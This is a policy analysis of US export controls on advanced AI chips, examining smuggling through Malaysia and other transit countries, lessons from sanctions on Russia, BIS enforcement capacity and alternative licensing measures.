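Malaysia imported a record $2.74 billion of GPUs in April 2025, according to TrendForce. TrendForce's figures imply imports of about $1.1 billion in January and an average of $1.3 billion a month in February and March, so imports roughly doubled in April, the last full month before the deadline. Lennart Heim, a researcher who follows the AI chip trade, had already noticed the rise in Taiwan's figures for March. He suggested that buyers might be rushing to beat the deadline, or that Malaysia might be processing the hardware before it went elsewhere.

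Imports in the following months would help to choose between Heim's explanations. They should fall after a rush, because buyers have already received what they would have ordered later, but stay high if there is a steady onward trade. Both articles came out before the deadline, so they cannot show which happened. A rush also doesn't explain the whole increase, because imports in January 2025 were already nearly three times the monthly average for 2024, and Nvidia was starting to sell its more expensive Blackwell servers in quantity.

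Honest data-centre operators had as much reason to hurry as smugglers did. But the Bangkok company reported to be Supermicro's customer seems to have hurried too, so advance warning of a licence requirement may temporarily increase smuggling. BIS gave much less warning in November 2026, when the new rule took effect within days of its announcement.

In July 2025, two months after dropping the Diffusion Rule, the administration was drafting a narrower rule that would have required licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Shilov's *US reportedly plans to curb sales of AI GPUs*. The rule never took effect. Shilov wrote at the time that the two countries were not major suspected smuggling hubs, unlike Singapore, which the draft left out.

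That omission would have let a smuggling network register its front company in Singapore, a short drive from Johor, and order the servers there without a licence. The network could have kept the same sellers, freight companies and brokers. The November 2026 rule covers both Malaysia and Singapore, so a network now has to move further away.

The draft may still have had an effect. In June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry said AI servers were not on the country's list of controlled goods, The Rakyat Post reports. On 14 July it began requiring permits for exports of high-performance US AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice before shipment, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* takes this as a sign that Malaysia preferred tighter controls to a reputation as a weak link. If so, Malaysia, a transit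 country, introduced its own permit requirement in response to the threat of a US licence requirement. But the Malaysian requirement was already in force when Gigabyte delivered its rack in late 2025, and the rack still ended up in Shanghai.

### The H20 ban and the reward for smuggling

From April to July 2025, the United States also blocked sales of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in those months. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, more than half of them B200s, a Blackwell model that had never been legal to sell there.

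A ban that removes legal supply should raise the price of smuggled chips, and so the reward for smuggling them. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI says that changes in export controls partly drove the growth in smuggling from 2024 to 2025, and that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States lifted the H20 ban. China then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether the black market recovered.

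There is no matching count for the three months before the ban, so the $1 billion figure doesn't show that the ban caused a surge. The figure is equivalent to about 8,000 chips a month, while Epoch AI's central estimate for the whole of 2025 averages 23,000 a month, so reporters probably traced only part of the trade. Epoch AI allows for higher sales per dealer in those months, but it bases this on the same newspaper report, so its estimate can't confirm a surge.

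The timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the H20 ban, which overlapped with the rush before the Diffusion Rule deadline and the arrival of Blackwell servers in large numbers. Any of these three events could have increased smuggling by itself. Some of the chips the newspaper traced may also be the same ones as in the Supermicro case.

A ban can increase smugglers' income and still leave Chinese companies with fewer chips. China had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s since the chip's introduction in 2024, so the ban removed more than $3 billion of supply a quarter. By the newspaper's figure, smuggled chips replaced less than a third of that value, even if the ban caused all of those sales. The true volume of smuggling was probably higher, but some of it would have happened without the ban.

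### What happened when the West cut off Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned exports to Russia of thousands of products, from processors to ball bearings. Many similar goods were not banned, so researchers have a large comparison group, which they lack for the chip rules. Russian customs records also list where the goods in each shipment were made and where they were shipped from.

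Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, used records of bans by 35 countries on about 6,000 products. They treated each combination of product and country of origin separately, such as German pumps or Japanese pumps, and compared how Russia's imports of banned and unbanned combinations changed after the invasion. The war disrupted nearly all of Russia's trade, but it should have affected both groups, so the difference between them estimates the bans' effect. The two groups had followed similar trends before the war, which makes the comparison more credible.

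Russia's imports of banned products from the countries that banned them fell by 55% relative to its other imports, but imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia, such as China and Turkey, rose by almost 150%. Total imports of the banned products fell by 27%, so the other routes replaced about half of what Russia had lost. Nearly all of the increase from friendly countries was rerouting, and about two-thirds of it was goods made in the countries that had banned them.

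Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports still lost 14% of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20%.

*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) examined trade through Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. These countries share a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross between them with few checks. The study compared how exports of sanctioned and other goods changed after the sanctions, both to these three countries and to the rest of the world. Relative to these comparisons, European exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 20% to 45%.

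About half of the additional exports never reached their declared destination. For example, traders would declare a shipment for Kazakhstan and send it by land across Russia, and it would disappear on the way. This resembles the alleged Earthmade scheme, in which servers went to China although the paperwork listed users in Malaysia and Singapore.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, followed brands instead, using records of individual Russian imports. This let them count a Western-brand product made in China and sold by a trader in Hong Kong, Serbia or the United Arab Emirates, which might never have passed through a Western country. The main results differ widely because they cover different routes and goods:

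| Replacement | Share of the lost trade it made up for |
|---|---|
| All other sources, for all sanctioned products | about half |
| European goods through Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic | about a tenth or less |
| Western-brand industrial and military-use goods sold by traders in neutral countries | about a fifth |
| Other brands of those industrial and military-use goods | 23–40% |

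Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2025) report in *The Eurasian Roundabout* that the route through the three countries replaced less than a tenth of the lost trade overall, but more than half for numerous products. The share for AI chips could be well above the average, because they are a single type of product with determined buyers.

Estimates also differ for the goods that matter most to Russia's army. The KSE Institute in Kyiv tracks 50 types of these goods. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) find that the value of imports fell by more than half for an extended period. They warn that their figures miss some trade, because Russia stopped publishing its own data and its partners have reasons to hide their sales. An earlier count put the fall in such imports at only about 10% for the first ten months of 2023.

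### How fast the trade moved, and what it cost

New routes into Russia through Central Asia and the Caucasus appeared within two to four months of the sanctions, according to *Lost in transit*. *Decision to leave* reports that almost a quarter of Russia's imports of sanctioned Western-brand goods came through combinations of product, brand and exporting country that the researchers had not seen before the sanctions. The share of these goods sold by traders in neutral countries grew until mid-2023, when it levelled off at around 40%.

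Rerouted goods cost more. Chupilkin and colleagues found that prices of sanctioned Western brands rose about 25% more than those of comparable goods from neutral brands. Korhonen and Simola found in *From sanctions to price surges* that prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when the goods came from countries that had imposed no sanctions.

Dependence on China has cost Russia even more. In 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for the same types of critical goods, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), the second edition of the KSE study. Across all suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price for most of the war. The researchers caution that such results depend heavily on how they group goods and treat extreme prices.

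In November 2026, smuggled AI servers sold for five or six times the US price, a higher mark-up than any of these averages. Demand for AI explains some of it. But if smuggling had moved easily and completely to new routes, competition between smugglers should have kept the mark-up much closer to the cost of opening a new route.

### When the pressure reached the transit countries

The sanctions on Russia mostly resemble the ban on China, because they restrict sales to the final destination. The November 2026 requirement applies earlier, in the countries that goods pass through. Western governments have tried this against Russia too, usually by threatening banks and traders, and trade on some routes shrank very quickly.

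India is the clearest example. Its monthly exports to Russia of one group of critical goods, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment, rose from $1–10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. In July, US deputy treasury secretary Wally Adeyemo had reportedly warned Indian banks about financing such trade. Risinger and colleagues report that the exports had dropped to $7 million by September.

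Malaysia sold Russia another group of goods, which includes bearings and optical parts. These sales peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million a month for most of 2025. Thailand's exports of critical goods reached a record $32 million in February 2025. Some trade may have moved from Malaysia to Thailand, but the two figures cover different ranges of goods, and Thailand has published no later data. The United Arab Emirates publishes no figures at this level of detail, so a route that moved there, or to another country with poor statistics, could seem to have disappeared.

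The European Union made a smaller change in February 2023, when it restricted the transit of military-use goods through Russia. The unusual exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic then began to shrink, slightly more for military-use goods, but remained substantial through the end of the year. Chupilkin and colleagues also found less rerouting in goods whose sellers usually rely on bank finance, which suggests banks can stop some trade that customs officers miss.

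These cases are more encouraging for the November 2026 rule than the overall Russian figures, because pressure on a transit country did reduce trade through it. But they don't show that the final buyer failed to get the goods, since India's exports to Russia could fall by 95% in a month while Russian buyers found the same components elsewhere.

### Why AI servers may behave differently

The Western sanctions on Russia covered goods from thousands of companies in dozens of countries. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that smugglers want, and a small number of manufacturers build them into servers. If Nvidia decides not to supply a country, as it reportedly decided for four countries in late November 2026, a front company there has few other places to order new machines. This should make displacement harder than it was for Russia.

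The high value of each server has the opposite effect. At $500,000 each, 2,000 eight-chip servers are worth $1 billion. Risinger and colleagues argue that Russia needs whole countries that ignore the export controls because its army uses large quantities of parts. A chip-smuggling network can make large profits with one willing company and one warehouse, and it can afford to replace both in another country.

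Buyers also need more support with an AI server than with a ball bearing, and Nvidia provides none for diverted systems. This makes a smuggled server worth less, whichever country it passed through. It therefore discourages smuggling in general but doesn't make it harder for smugglers to move their routes to another country.

Finally, Russia and China have different alternatives. Russia could often switch to a Chinese brand. Chinese AI companies can buy domestic chips, which are less powerful, or rent Nvidia's chips abroad. The new limit on renting could therefore make new smuggling routes more profitable.

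The Russian result is therefore only a starting point for guessing what will happen with chips. Suppose that 80 of every 100 smuggled servers pass through the five countries and that the licence requirement stops half of those. If half of the 40 stopped servers then find another route, as with Russia's imports, 80 of the 100 still reach China, so total smuggling falls by only a fifth even though smuggling through the five countries has halved.

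### Where smuggling could move now

McGuire told ChinaTalk that smugglers would inevitably move from Malaysia to "Bhutan or Nepal or somewhere else" unless the United States adopted something broader. Fedasiuk also says the government might want to examine other markets outside the rule.

There was no known report of such a move by early December 2026, but the rule had been in force for only about two weeks. If chip smugglers need as long as the traders who supplied Russia, new routes should appear between mid-January and mid-March 2027. They could take longer because Nvidia's halt and the long wait for new B300s slow everyone's orders, and because smugglers can first buy used servers already in Malaysia or Singapore and move them to China without going through a new country.

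Smugglers would have trouble hiding large orders in small countries such as Bhutan and Nepal. A front company in Johor can claim to be one of many firms equipping new data centres, but a manufacturer would question a $50 million server order from a company in Kathmandu. The shipment would also stand out in Taiwan's monthly export figures, as the growth in exports to Malaysia did.

A large country with a real data-centre industry would offer better cover. India is one candidate, since C4ADS has already found restricted chips passing through it. However, Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that the main question about India so far has been whether its power grid can support data centres, rather than transshipment. Taiwan is another candidate, given the B300 case. Smugglers could also go back to buying chips in the United States and lying about what is in the boxes, as several networks are alleged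 to have done.

Smuggling that moved to such places would be hard to see in trade data. KSE's researchers had this problem with Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which import so many Western goods for ordinary reasons that nobody can identify the share that goes on to Russia. An extra $500 million of servers a year would be obvious in Nepal's imports but could look like normal growth in India's.

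Several things could limit how much smuggling moves to other countries. The Commerce Department can extend the requirement to more countries, but probably only after smugglers had used them for a while. Suppliers' new duty to ask foreign data centres about their customers already applies in every country. Pressure on banks might work as well as it seems to have in India, since large chip orders also need finance.

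Checks on the chips themselves would apply wherever smugglers went, so a missing server would be treated the same in Nepal as in Malaysia. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to verify where chips are, who has them and what they are used for. BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks. The methods would take about a year to introduce, at least three times as long as traders needed to open new routes to Russia.

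## Can the United States and the transit countries enforce such rules?

The United States can enforce the new requirement fairly well against manufacturers, which keep records and own property that American courts can reach. It is much less able to watch a buyer in Johor or Bangkok that gets a licence and then sends some of its servers to China. BIS has at most a few dozen officials abroad, and they check every kind of controlled product. The host governments could do more of this checking, but Malaysia, the best documented of them, does not know who imports the chips, and its permit requirement may not apply to most sales to China.

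### After BIS grants a licence

Suppose a company in Johor applies to BIS for a license to buy 100 eight-chip servers. Before BIS approves the sale, someone should confirm that the company has a building, enough electricity and real customers. After the servers ship, someone has to confirm that they reached that building and not a freight company's warehouse. The most useful visit comes months later, because the company could show an officer all 100 servers on the day they arrive and send them to China the following week. If 20 are missing at that later visit and the company cannot explain why, BIS has to refuse its next application, warn its suppliers and open a case.

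BIS rarely checks buyers on site before it decides on a licence application. It completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, in which an officer investigates the buyer before the goods ship, and the other 1,786 took place after shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-licence check. Many of those applications were probably routine. But a licence requirement meant to expose front companies depends on what officials learn before the servers ship, so BIS would need to do far more pre-licence checks.

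An officer visiting after delivery can check a random sample of servers instead of counting them all. The officer can pick serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's list and ask to see those machines running, which would also expose dummy servers. Nvidia at first could not find 37% of the chips Megaspeed had imported. If a company had sent away that share of its servers, ten random picks would have a 99% chance of including at least one missing server. If it had sent away only 5%, ten picks would miss all of them 60% of the time, and the officer would need about 60 picks for a 95% chance of finding one.

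Picking servers at random helps less when the company has a plausible excuse. It can say that a missing server is at another site, or still in its box because the building isn't finished. To check, an officer has to visit the other site too, preferably on the same day so that nobody can move the machines between visits.

BIS officers posted to US embassies and consulates do about 88% of the checks. Staff of the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports, do some of the rest. In a review of firearms exports, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that BIS had no guidance to ensure that these staff were qualified and impartial. The same concern applies to AI chips, since a trade promoter may be reluctant to question a company that buys hundreds of millions of dollars of American technology.

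### BIS's money and staff

CNAS compared smugglers' profits of about $140 million with BIS's enforcement budget, which was then roughly $55 million a year. That budget had risen to $87 million by fiscal year 2025, according to Peters's *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), testimony by the official in charge of export enforcement. In the table below, the later enforcement figures come from Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), testimony by the head of BIS, and the totals for the whole bureau come from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

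| Fiscal year | Enforcement budget | Whole bureau | Enforcement positions | Enforcement officials abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $122 million | $235 million | 299 | 25 |
| 2027 (requested) | $301 million | $450 million | 669 | 65 |

Congress had not approved the 2027 request by late November. A Senate draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, would give BIS $414.2 million, most of what it asked for. For 2026, the administration asked for $303 million, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and BIS received $235 million. The government is running at roughly 2026 funding levels until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), so for now BIS has to enforce the November rule with about that much.

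The gap that CNAS pointed out has not closed. At a resale price of 1.5 times the manufacturer's, the $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro case would have earned the network $255 million before costs, twice the 2026 enforcement budget, from about three weeks of shipments. BIS doesn't have to match the smugglers' spending, though, because it can hold up a $50 million order with a letter to the manufacturer and needs money mainly to identify which orders to stop.

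BIS has fewer investigators than positions. It has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), citing The Atlantic. Kessler's figure of 25 may include unfilled posts or officials who are not agents. Former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled employees, including some experts in chips or enforcement, left the Commerce Department in 18 months.

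The Commerce Department moved some agents, usually three or four at a time, to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's security detail. The department acknowledges the temporary assignments and says he faced serious threats. The assignments took only about 2% of the agents, but Kessler told Congress in July that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

As of mid-2025, BIS had also not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, even though its workload had grown significantly, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). BIS officials told GAO that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from forecasting more than a year ahead.

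Licensing has also slowed. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025. In fiscal year 2023, it took 38 days while handling nearly 38,000 applications, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Applications for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in the same article. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) links the slower pace to staff turnover and the long government shutdown, among other causes. A case-by-case decision about an unfamiliar company in Johor could easily take longer than one about a Canadian buyer.

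The new requirement may not add many applications, however. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs in the first four months of 2025. If they had all arrived in $500,000 servers, ordered 100 at a time, that would have been about 130 orders, or nearly 390 a year, which is little more than 1% of the applications BIS already handles. Even if the five countries together produced four times as many as Malaysia, the total would rise by about 5%. But each of these applications takes much more work than a routine one, and BIS's 2027 request for 38 more positions in the unit that handles licences and supply-chain investigations predates the rule.

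### How often could an officer visit one site?

BIS's 1,840 checks average about 25 per country. Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). BIS does not say how many of its checks take place in Malaysia or how many concern AI chips, so the table shows several possibilities.

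| Checks in Malaysia per year | Share spent on data centres | Average time between visits to one site |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | a quarter | 19 years |
| 25 | all | 4.7 years |
| 65 | all | 1.8 years |
| 100 | all | 14 months |

The third row shows what might happen if Congress funded 65 officials abroad and the number of checks rose in proportion. Only the last row comes near an annual visit, and it requires four times the average number of checks, all at data centres.

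These figures could be too pessimistic. Malaysia probably gets more checks than the average country because it is a known transit point, some of the 117 projects are not finished, and BIS can skip sites that hold few advanced chips. But smuggled servers may also pass through rented warehouses that don't appear on any list of data centres. There is no comparable count for the other four countries. If each had half as many sites as Malaysia, the five would have about 350 sites. At 25 checks per country a year, officers could visit each site about once every three years if they checked nothing else.

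BIS could follow up on about one in 16 of the estimated 390 Malaysian orders a year. A large buyer would use up these visits quickly. Licensing Megaspeed's chips in batches, for example, would have required 13 counts, about half the checks an average country gets in a year.

### When inspectors find something

More visits help only if BIS acts on the results. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, a former Commerce employee said that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites where Nvidia chips had been delivered, and that the department's directors did nothing. *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, a later CBS News report, cites a source who counted 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips and third-party companies. Four people said that dozens of such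 cases had almost stopped in 2025 and that investigators began sending cases to the FBI instead.

Lutnick's spokesman calls any allegation that Lutnick interfered "completely false", and all of CBS's sources are anonymous. Still, parts of the public record fit the sources' account. The Federal Register shows no additions to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026. BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS did not add the company to the list until 17 months later. RedState reports that on 20 November 2026 the department's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

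If the former officials are right, 40 more officers abroad would have produced more warnings, but the same directors would have ignored them. Under a licence requirement, a company gets no new servers if officials do nothing, because they must approve its application first. The requirement does not help with servers the company already has.

Peters wants Congress to raise the penalties as well. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. For a $50 million server order, that is $100 million, so the ceiling matters more in small cases. Collecting the money is the harder problem. BIS's largest recent fines, $252 million against Applied Materials and $95 million against Cadence Design Systems, were against big American companies that could pay. A shell company in Kuala Lumpur may have no assets left by the time BIS finds it.

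### Malaysia's permit requirement and its gaps

The directive behind Malaysia's July 2025 permit requirement seems to be narrower than the trade ministry's announcement suggested. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the ministry issued it under a "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods not on Malaysia's control list. An exporter must give the ministry 30 days' notice only if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips may serve a "restricted activity". Restricted activities are work on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or transactions with someone engaged in such work. The ministry then decides whether the shipment needs a permit.

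On this reading, a broker in Kuala Lumpur could sell servers to a Chinese chatbot company and argue that nothing suggested a link to weapons. The directive might cover a sale to a company that also supplies a missile programme, if the broker had reason to suspect that connection. Baker McKenzie says it is unclear how closely the ministry will scrutinize chips going to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI uses. Chips on Malaysia's main control list always need a permit, but in June 2025 the ministry said AI servers were not on the list.

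Where the directive applies, it strongly supports US controls. A permit application must include a re-export licence from the country the chips came from, so an exporter of American chips would need BIS's permission first. The directive also covers goods that only pass through Malaysia. If it applied to any shipment to China, instead of only those with a suspected link to weapons, Malaysia would in effect enforce the US licence requirement at its own ports.

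Ministers' statements in November suggest that they were still discovering the gap. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he could not see which law would apply if the company bought the chips for its own data centres. He was considering a new law requiring anyone planning a data centre to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs. A week later his deputy said that customs and other agencies would help review shipments for illegal re-exports, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

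The Rakyat Post reports that by the end of November Malaysia's government had acknowledged it had no specific law to stop people physically re-exporting chips. The deputy minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that operators using chips made with advanced processes of five nanometres or below had to follow BIS's new rules. Malaysia has also promised to tell operators not to host or serve the companies BIS blacklisted. Such instructions can influence companies that run data centres and want to keep their approvals, but a broker with a rented warehouse has no such approvals to lose.

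Johari has asked Nvidia for its know-your-customer records and the names of its Malaysian buyers, and the US government for a list of importers. He wants to list these companies in a public registry and check whether their equipment later leaves the country, according to HeadTopics' *Malaysia asks US for list of Nvidia chip importers*. Nvidia may not have a complete list, because server makers such as Gigabyte handle many of the sales.

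BIS will soon have a better list, drawn from licence applications and suppliers' monthly reports. If BIS shared the names on it with Malaysian customs, port officers could recognise a licensed company's servers leaving the country. The list would still miss most of the chips that arrived before the rule.

### Why Singapore charged fraud

In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use the servers that had gone on to Malaysia. No verdict is publicly known as of early December 2026.

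Singapore has its own export control law but does not automatically enforce other countries' controls. Deceiving a supplier, however, is a crime under Singapore's ordinary criminal law, so prosecutors can bring a case without establishing whether the sale broke US rules or finding the servers in China. They mainly need to show that the buyer made the supplier a promise knowing it was false.

A fraud charge works best when the supplier was deceived and is willing to help. If people inside the supplier knew where the servers were going, as prosecutors allege in the American Supermicro case, the defence can argue that the supplier wasn't deceived. Suppliers may also be slow to hand over records that make their own checks look bad. This may help explain why Singapore complained publicly that Supermicro's cooperation was limited, a claim the company disputes.

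The later Singapore case over 917 servers relies on a different offence, which concerns what the buyers had reason to believe about their supplier's conduct. That offence could apply to resellers who never made a promise to a manufacturer themselves. Singapore also has the clearest record among the transit countries of working with BIS on site. Its officials joined the June 2025 check at Megaspeed, though Singapore reportedly got little American help in return.

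### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Much less is known about the other three countries. Thailand has partly implemented controls under a 2019 law on trade in goods related to weapons of mass destruction. Indonesia has no dedicated law. Brazil controls sensitive exports under a 1995 law written mainly for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology. None of the three is known to have prosecuted anyone for diverting AI chips.

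Without a suitable law, a Thai or Indonesian prosecutor would probably have to look for fraud or a false customs declaration. Describing servers as computer parts could lead to a customs charge, but only if someone opens the boxes. If press reports about the Supermicro buyer are right, Thailand also has a reason not to investigate closely, because an investigation would involve a company that had a part in the government's own AI plans.

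### Why a host government might help or refuse

BIS officers have no police powers in Malaysia or Thailand. They need the company's consent, and usually the host government's cooperation, to enter a warehouse, so a government that refuses visits can make end-use checks almost impossible.

The November rule gives governments a reason to cooperate, because BIS considers a country's export controls and its help with enforcement when it decides on licences. Honest data-centre companies therefore stand to gain if their own government catches smugglers. Malaysia, for example, has a large data-centre industry to protect. BIS also says that trade agreements require several countries, which it does not name, to align with US controls and coordinate on enforcement.

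In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. A lower status could affect many goods besides AI chips. But these measures would also hurt American companies that run data centres in the region, which makes the harshest threats less believable. A government can also say, as Malaysia has, that it lacks the law or the information to stop smuggling, and argue that this is different from tolerating it.

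Transit countries also have reasons to resist. Enforcing American rules takes customs officers and money, while most of the security benefit goes to the United States. Malaysia also wants Chinese investment. On 1 December its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that he would not accept conditions barring companies from China or elsewhere from investing and producing chips in the country, HeadTopics reports. He was talking about factories, which Malaysia can keep open while stopping servers from leaving for China. But his statement suggests that Malaysia might not cooperate if Washington asked for broader limits on Chinese business.

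A government that uncovers a smuggling case also gives BIS evidence that chips are being smuggled through its ports, and BIS could treat this as a reason to refuse more licences. If BIS wants host governments to report what they find, it has to treat a prosecution as a sign of good controls.

### Does the rule need inspectors or save them work?

One view is that a country-wide rule can work only as well as its inspections. A company that obtains a licence by lying can import servers with more legal cover than it had before. On the 2025 figures, BIS would hardly ever visit the buyer beforehand, and it might not visit for years afterwards. When the buyer is a real operator such as Megaspeed, only an on-site count can reveal that some of the servers are gone.

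The opposing view is that the rule saves inspectors' time because possession without a licence becomes suspicious in itself. Before the rule, an officer who found 50 new servers in a Kuala Lumpur warehouse had to find out where they were going next, because the owner could have bought them lawfully. Now the officer can ask for the licence. If there is none, the owner has to explain, and BIS can stop sales to that company without proving any plan to ship to China.

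For now, a server without a licence may have an innocent explanation. The owner may have bought it before 19 November 2026, may have received it under the 30-day allowance for goods in transit, or may be American-owned. Malaysia alone imported billions of dollars' worth of chips before the rule, so servers without licences are still normal there. The manufacturer's records can settle the question by showing when it sold that serial number and to whom. As older machines wear out, fewer servers will predate the rule, and a model that first goes on sale in 2027 cannot predate it.

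Inspectors can also use licence files to choose which sites to visit. Suppose that 6 of Malaysia's 117 sites divert chips and officers can make 25 visits a year. If they choose sites at random, they would reach 1.3 of the six on average. If analysts first compare each site's licensed servers with its power supply and pick out 30 doubtful sites, including five of the six, 25 visits to sites on that list would reach about four on average. These numbers are invented, but the gain is realistic if BIS has enough analysts to make the comparison. Its 2027 request includes 57 new staff for enforcement leads and prosecutions.

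The second view is stronger for front companies, resellers and unlicensed stock, where a missing document can make a long investigation unnecessary. It is weaker for licensed companies that divert part of what they buy, because their documents are in order. BIS could concentrate its few visits on those companies, starting with the largest buyers. Remote checks of chip locations could reduce the number of trips, but someone would still have to investigate when a server stopped responding.

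## Would a worldwide licence or narrower measures work better?

A worldwide licence requirement would leave smugglers fewer countries to move to than the five-country rule does. But BIS can't tell from a licence whether a server has left its building after delivery. Location checks on the chips can detect this, though only after the sale and while the chips are running. BIS could combine the two measures by making location checks a condition of its licences, which looks more promising than either measure alone.

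The table compares the November 2026 rule with its main rivals. The entries are rough judgements.

| Measure | Catches a new front company? | Leaves countries uncovered? | Detects chips that move after delivery? | Burden on honest buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for five countries | Often, if officials check well | Yes | No | Heavy in those countries |
| Licence worldwide | Often, if officials check well | Only those it exempts | No | Heavy almost everywhere |
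| Notice of very large purchases worldwide | Only if it orders a lot | No | No | Light |
| Faster additions to the Entity List | No | No | No | Very light |
| Stricter customer checks by sellers | Sometimes | No | No | Moderate |
| Rewards for informants | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | None |
| Location checks on chips | No | No, if all exported chips have them | Yes, once the chips are running | Light, but some buyers may distrust them |

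### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has written a worldwide licence requirement once before, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence for advanced chips going to any buyer in any country, but relaxed the requirement for some countries (Mondaq, 2025). Sellers could ship to 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, without applying. For many other countries, BIS would presume approval until the country reached a cap on its total computing power. For the most sensitive countries, it would presume refusal.

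Data-centre companies could also apply for a standing authorisation instead of a licence for each purchase. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could get one for sites around the world if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in those countries and no more than 7% in any other single country.

This would have covered India and Nepal as well as Malaysia, so a smuggling network would have gained much less by moving. But Taiwan, where the B300 case arose, was exempt.

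The exception for small orders was a bigger weakness, and Burga expected it to be the system's weakest part. Its limit was 26.9 million TPP per company per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Epoch AI puts the alleged Supermicro scheme at 141,000 H100-equivalents over two years. A network could have bought that many in the same period without a licence by splitting its orders among 42 companies.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. A BIS spokesperson called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. The stated objection was that the rule burdened American companies and innovation, not that it would fail to stop smuggling.

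Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possible replacements for the rule, including a stricter worldwide system without country tiers, an end to exceptions for small orders, and targeted controls on Southeast Asia and other smuggling hubs. In March 2026 the administration was drafting a worldwide system again, according to *Washington locks down AI chips with sweeping global licensing regime* (2026). The draft required approval for almost all AI chip exports, with closer scrutiny of bigger purchases and agreements between governments for the largest. In November BIS chose targeted controls instead.

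### Watching only the largest purchases

McGuire has proposed a middle option between a list of five countries and a worldwide licence, in which US officials would see every very large purchase of AI chips anywhere in the world. This would help when smuggling moves to unlisted countries, because officials would see a $50 million order from Kathmandu as well as one from Johor. Most honest buyers place orders too small to be affected.

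Much depends on what counts as very large. If the threshold were 10,000 H100-equivalents per buyer per year, a network the size of the alleged Supermicro scheme could stay below it with eight companies. At 200, the limit Burga proposed for suspected smuggling hubs, the network would need more than 350 companies. A low threshold would make things much harder for smugglers, because each company would have to convince a seller that it was real. But it would also cover thousands of universities, hospitals and small firms.

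The US government could also require sellers only to notify it of a sale, not to wait for permission. CNAS has drafted regulations for this. Honest buyers would lose little time, and BIS could still compare orders from different sellers. But if officials did nothing, the servers would ship, whereas a licence requirement would hold them until officials approved the sale.

### The case against wider controls

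Critics of wide controls say these measures cost American companies sales, offend friendly governments and help Chinese chipmakers. When the Diffusion Rule came out, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, warned that pressing countries to choose between the United States and China could alienate partners and strengthen China's position. Burga favours controls but accepts part of this argument. He writes that blanket restrictions push buyers towards foreign suppliers and give manufacturers a reason to design American parts out of their products.

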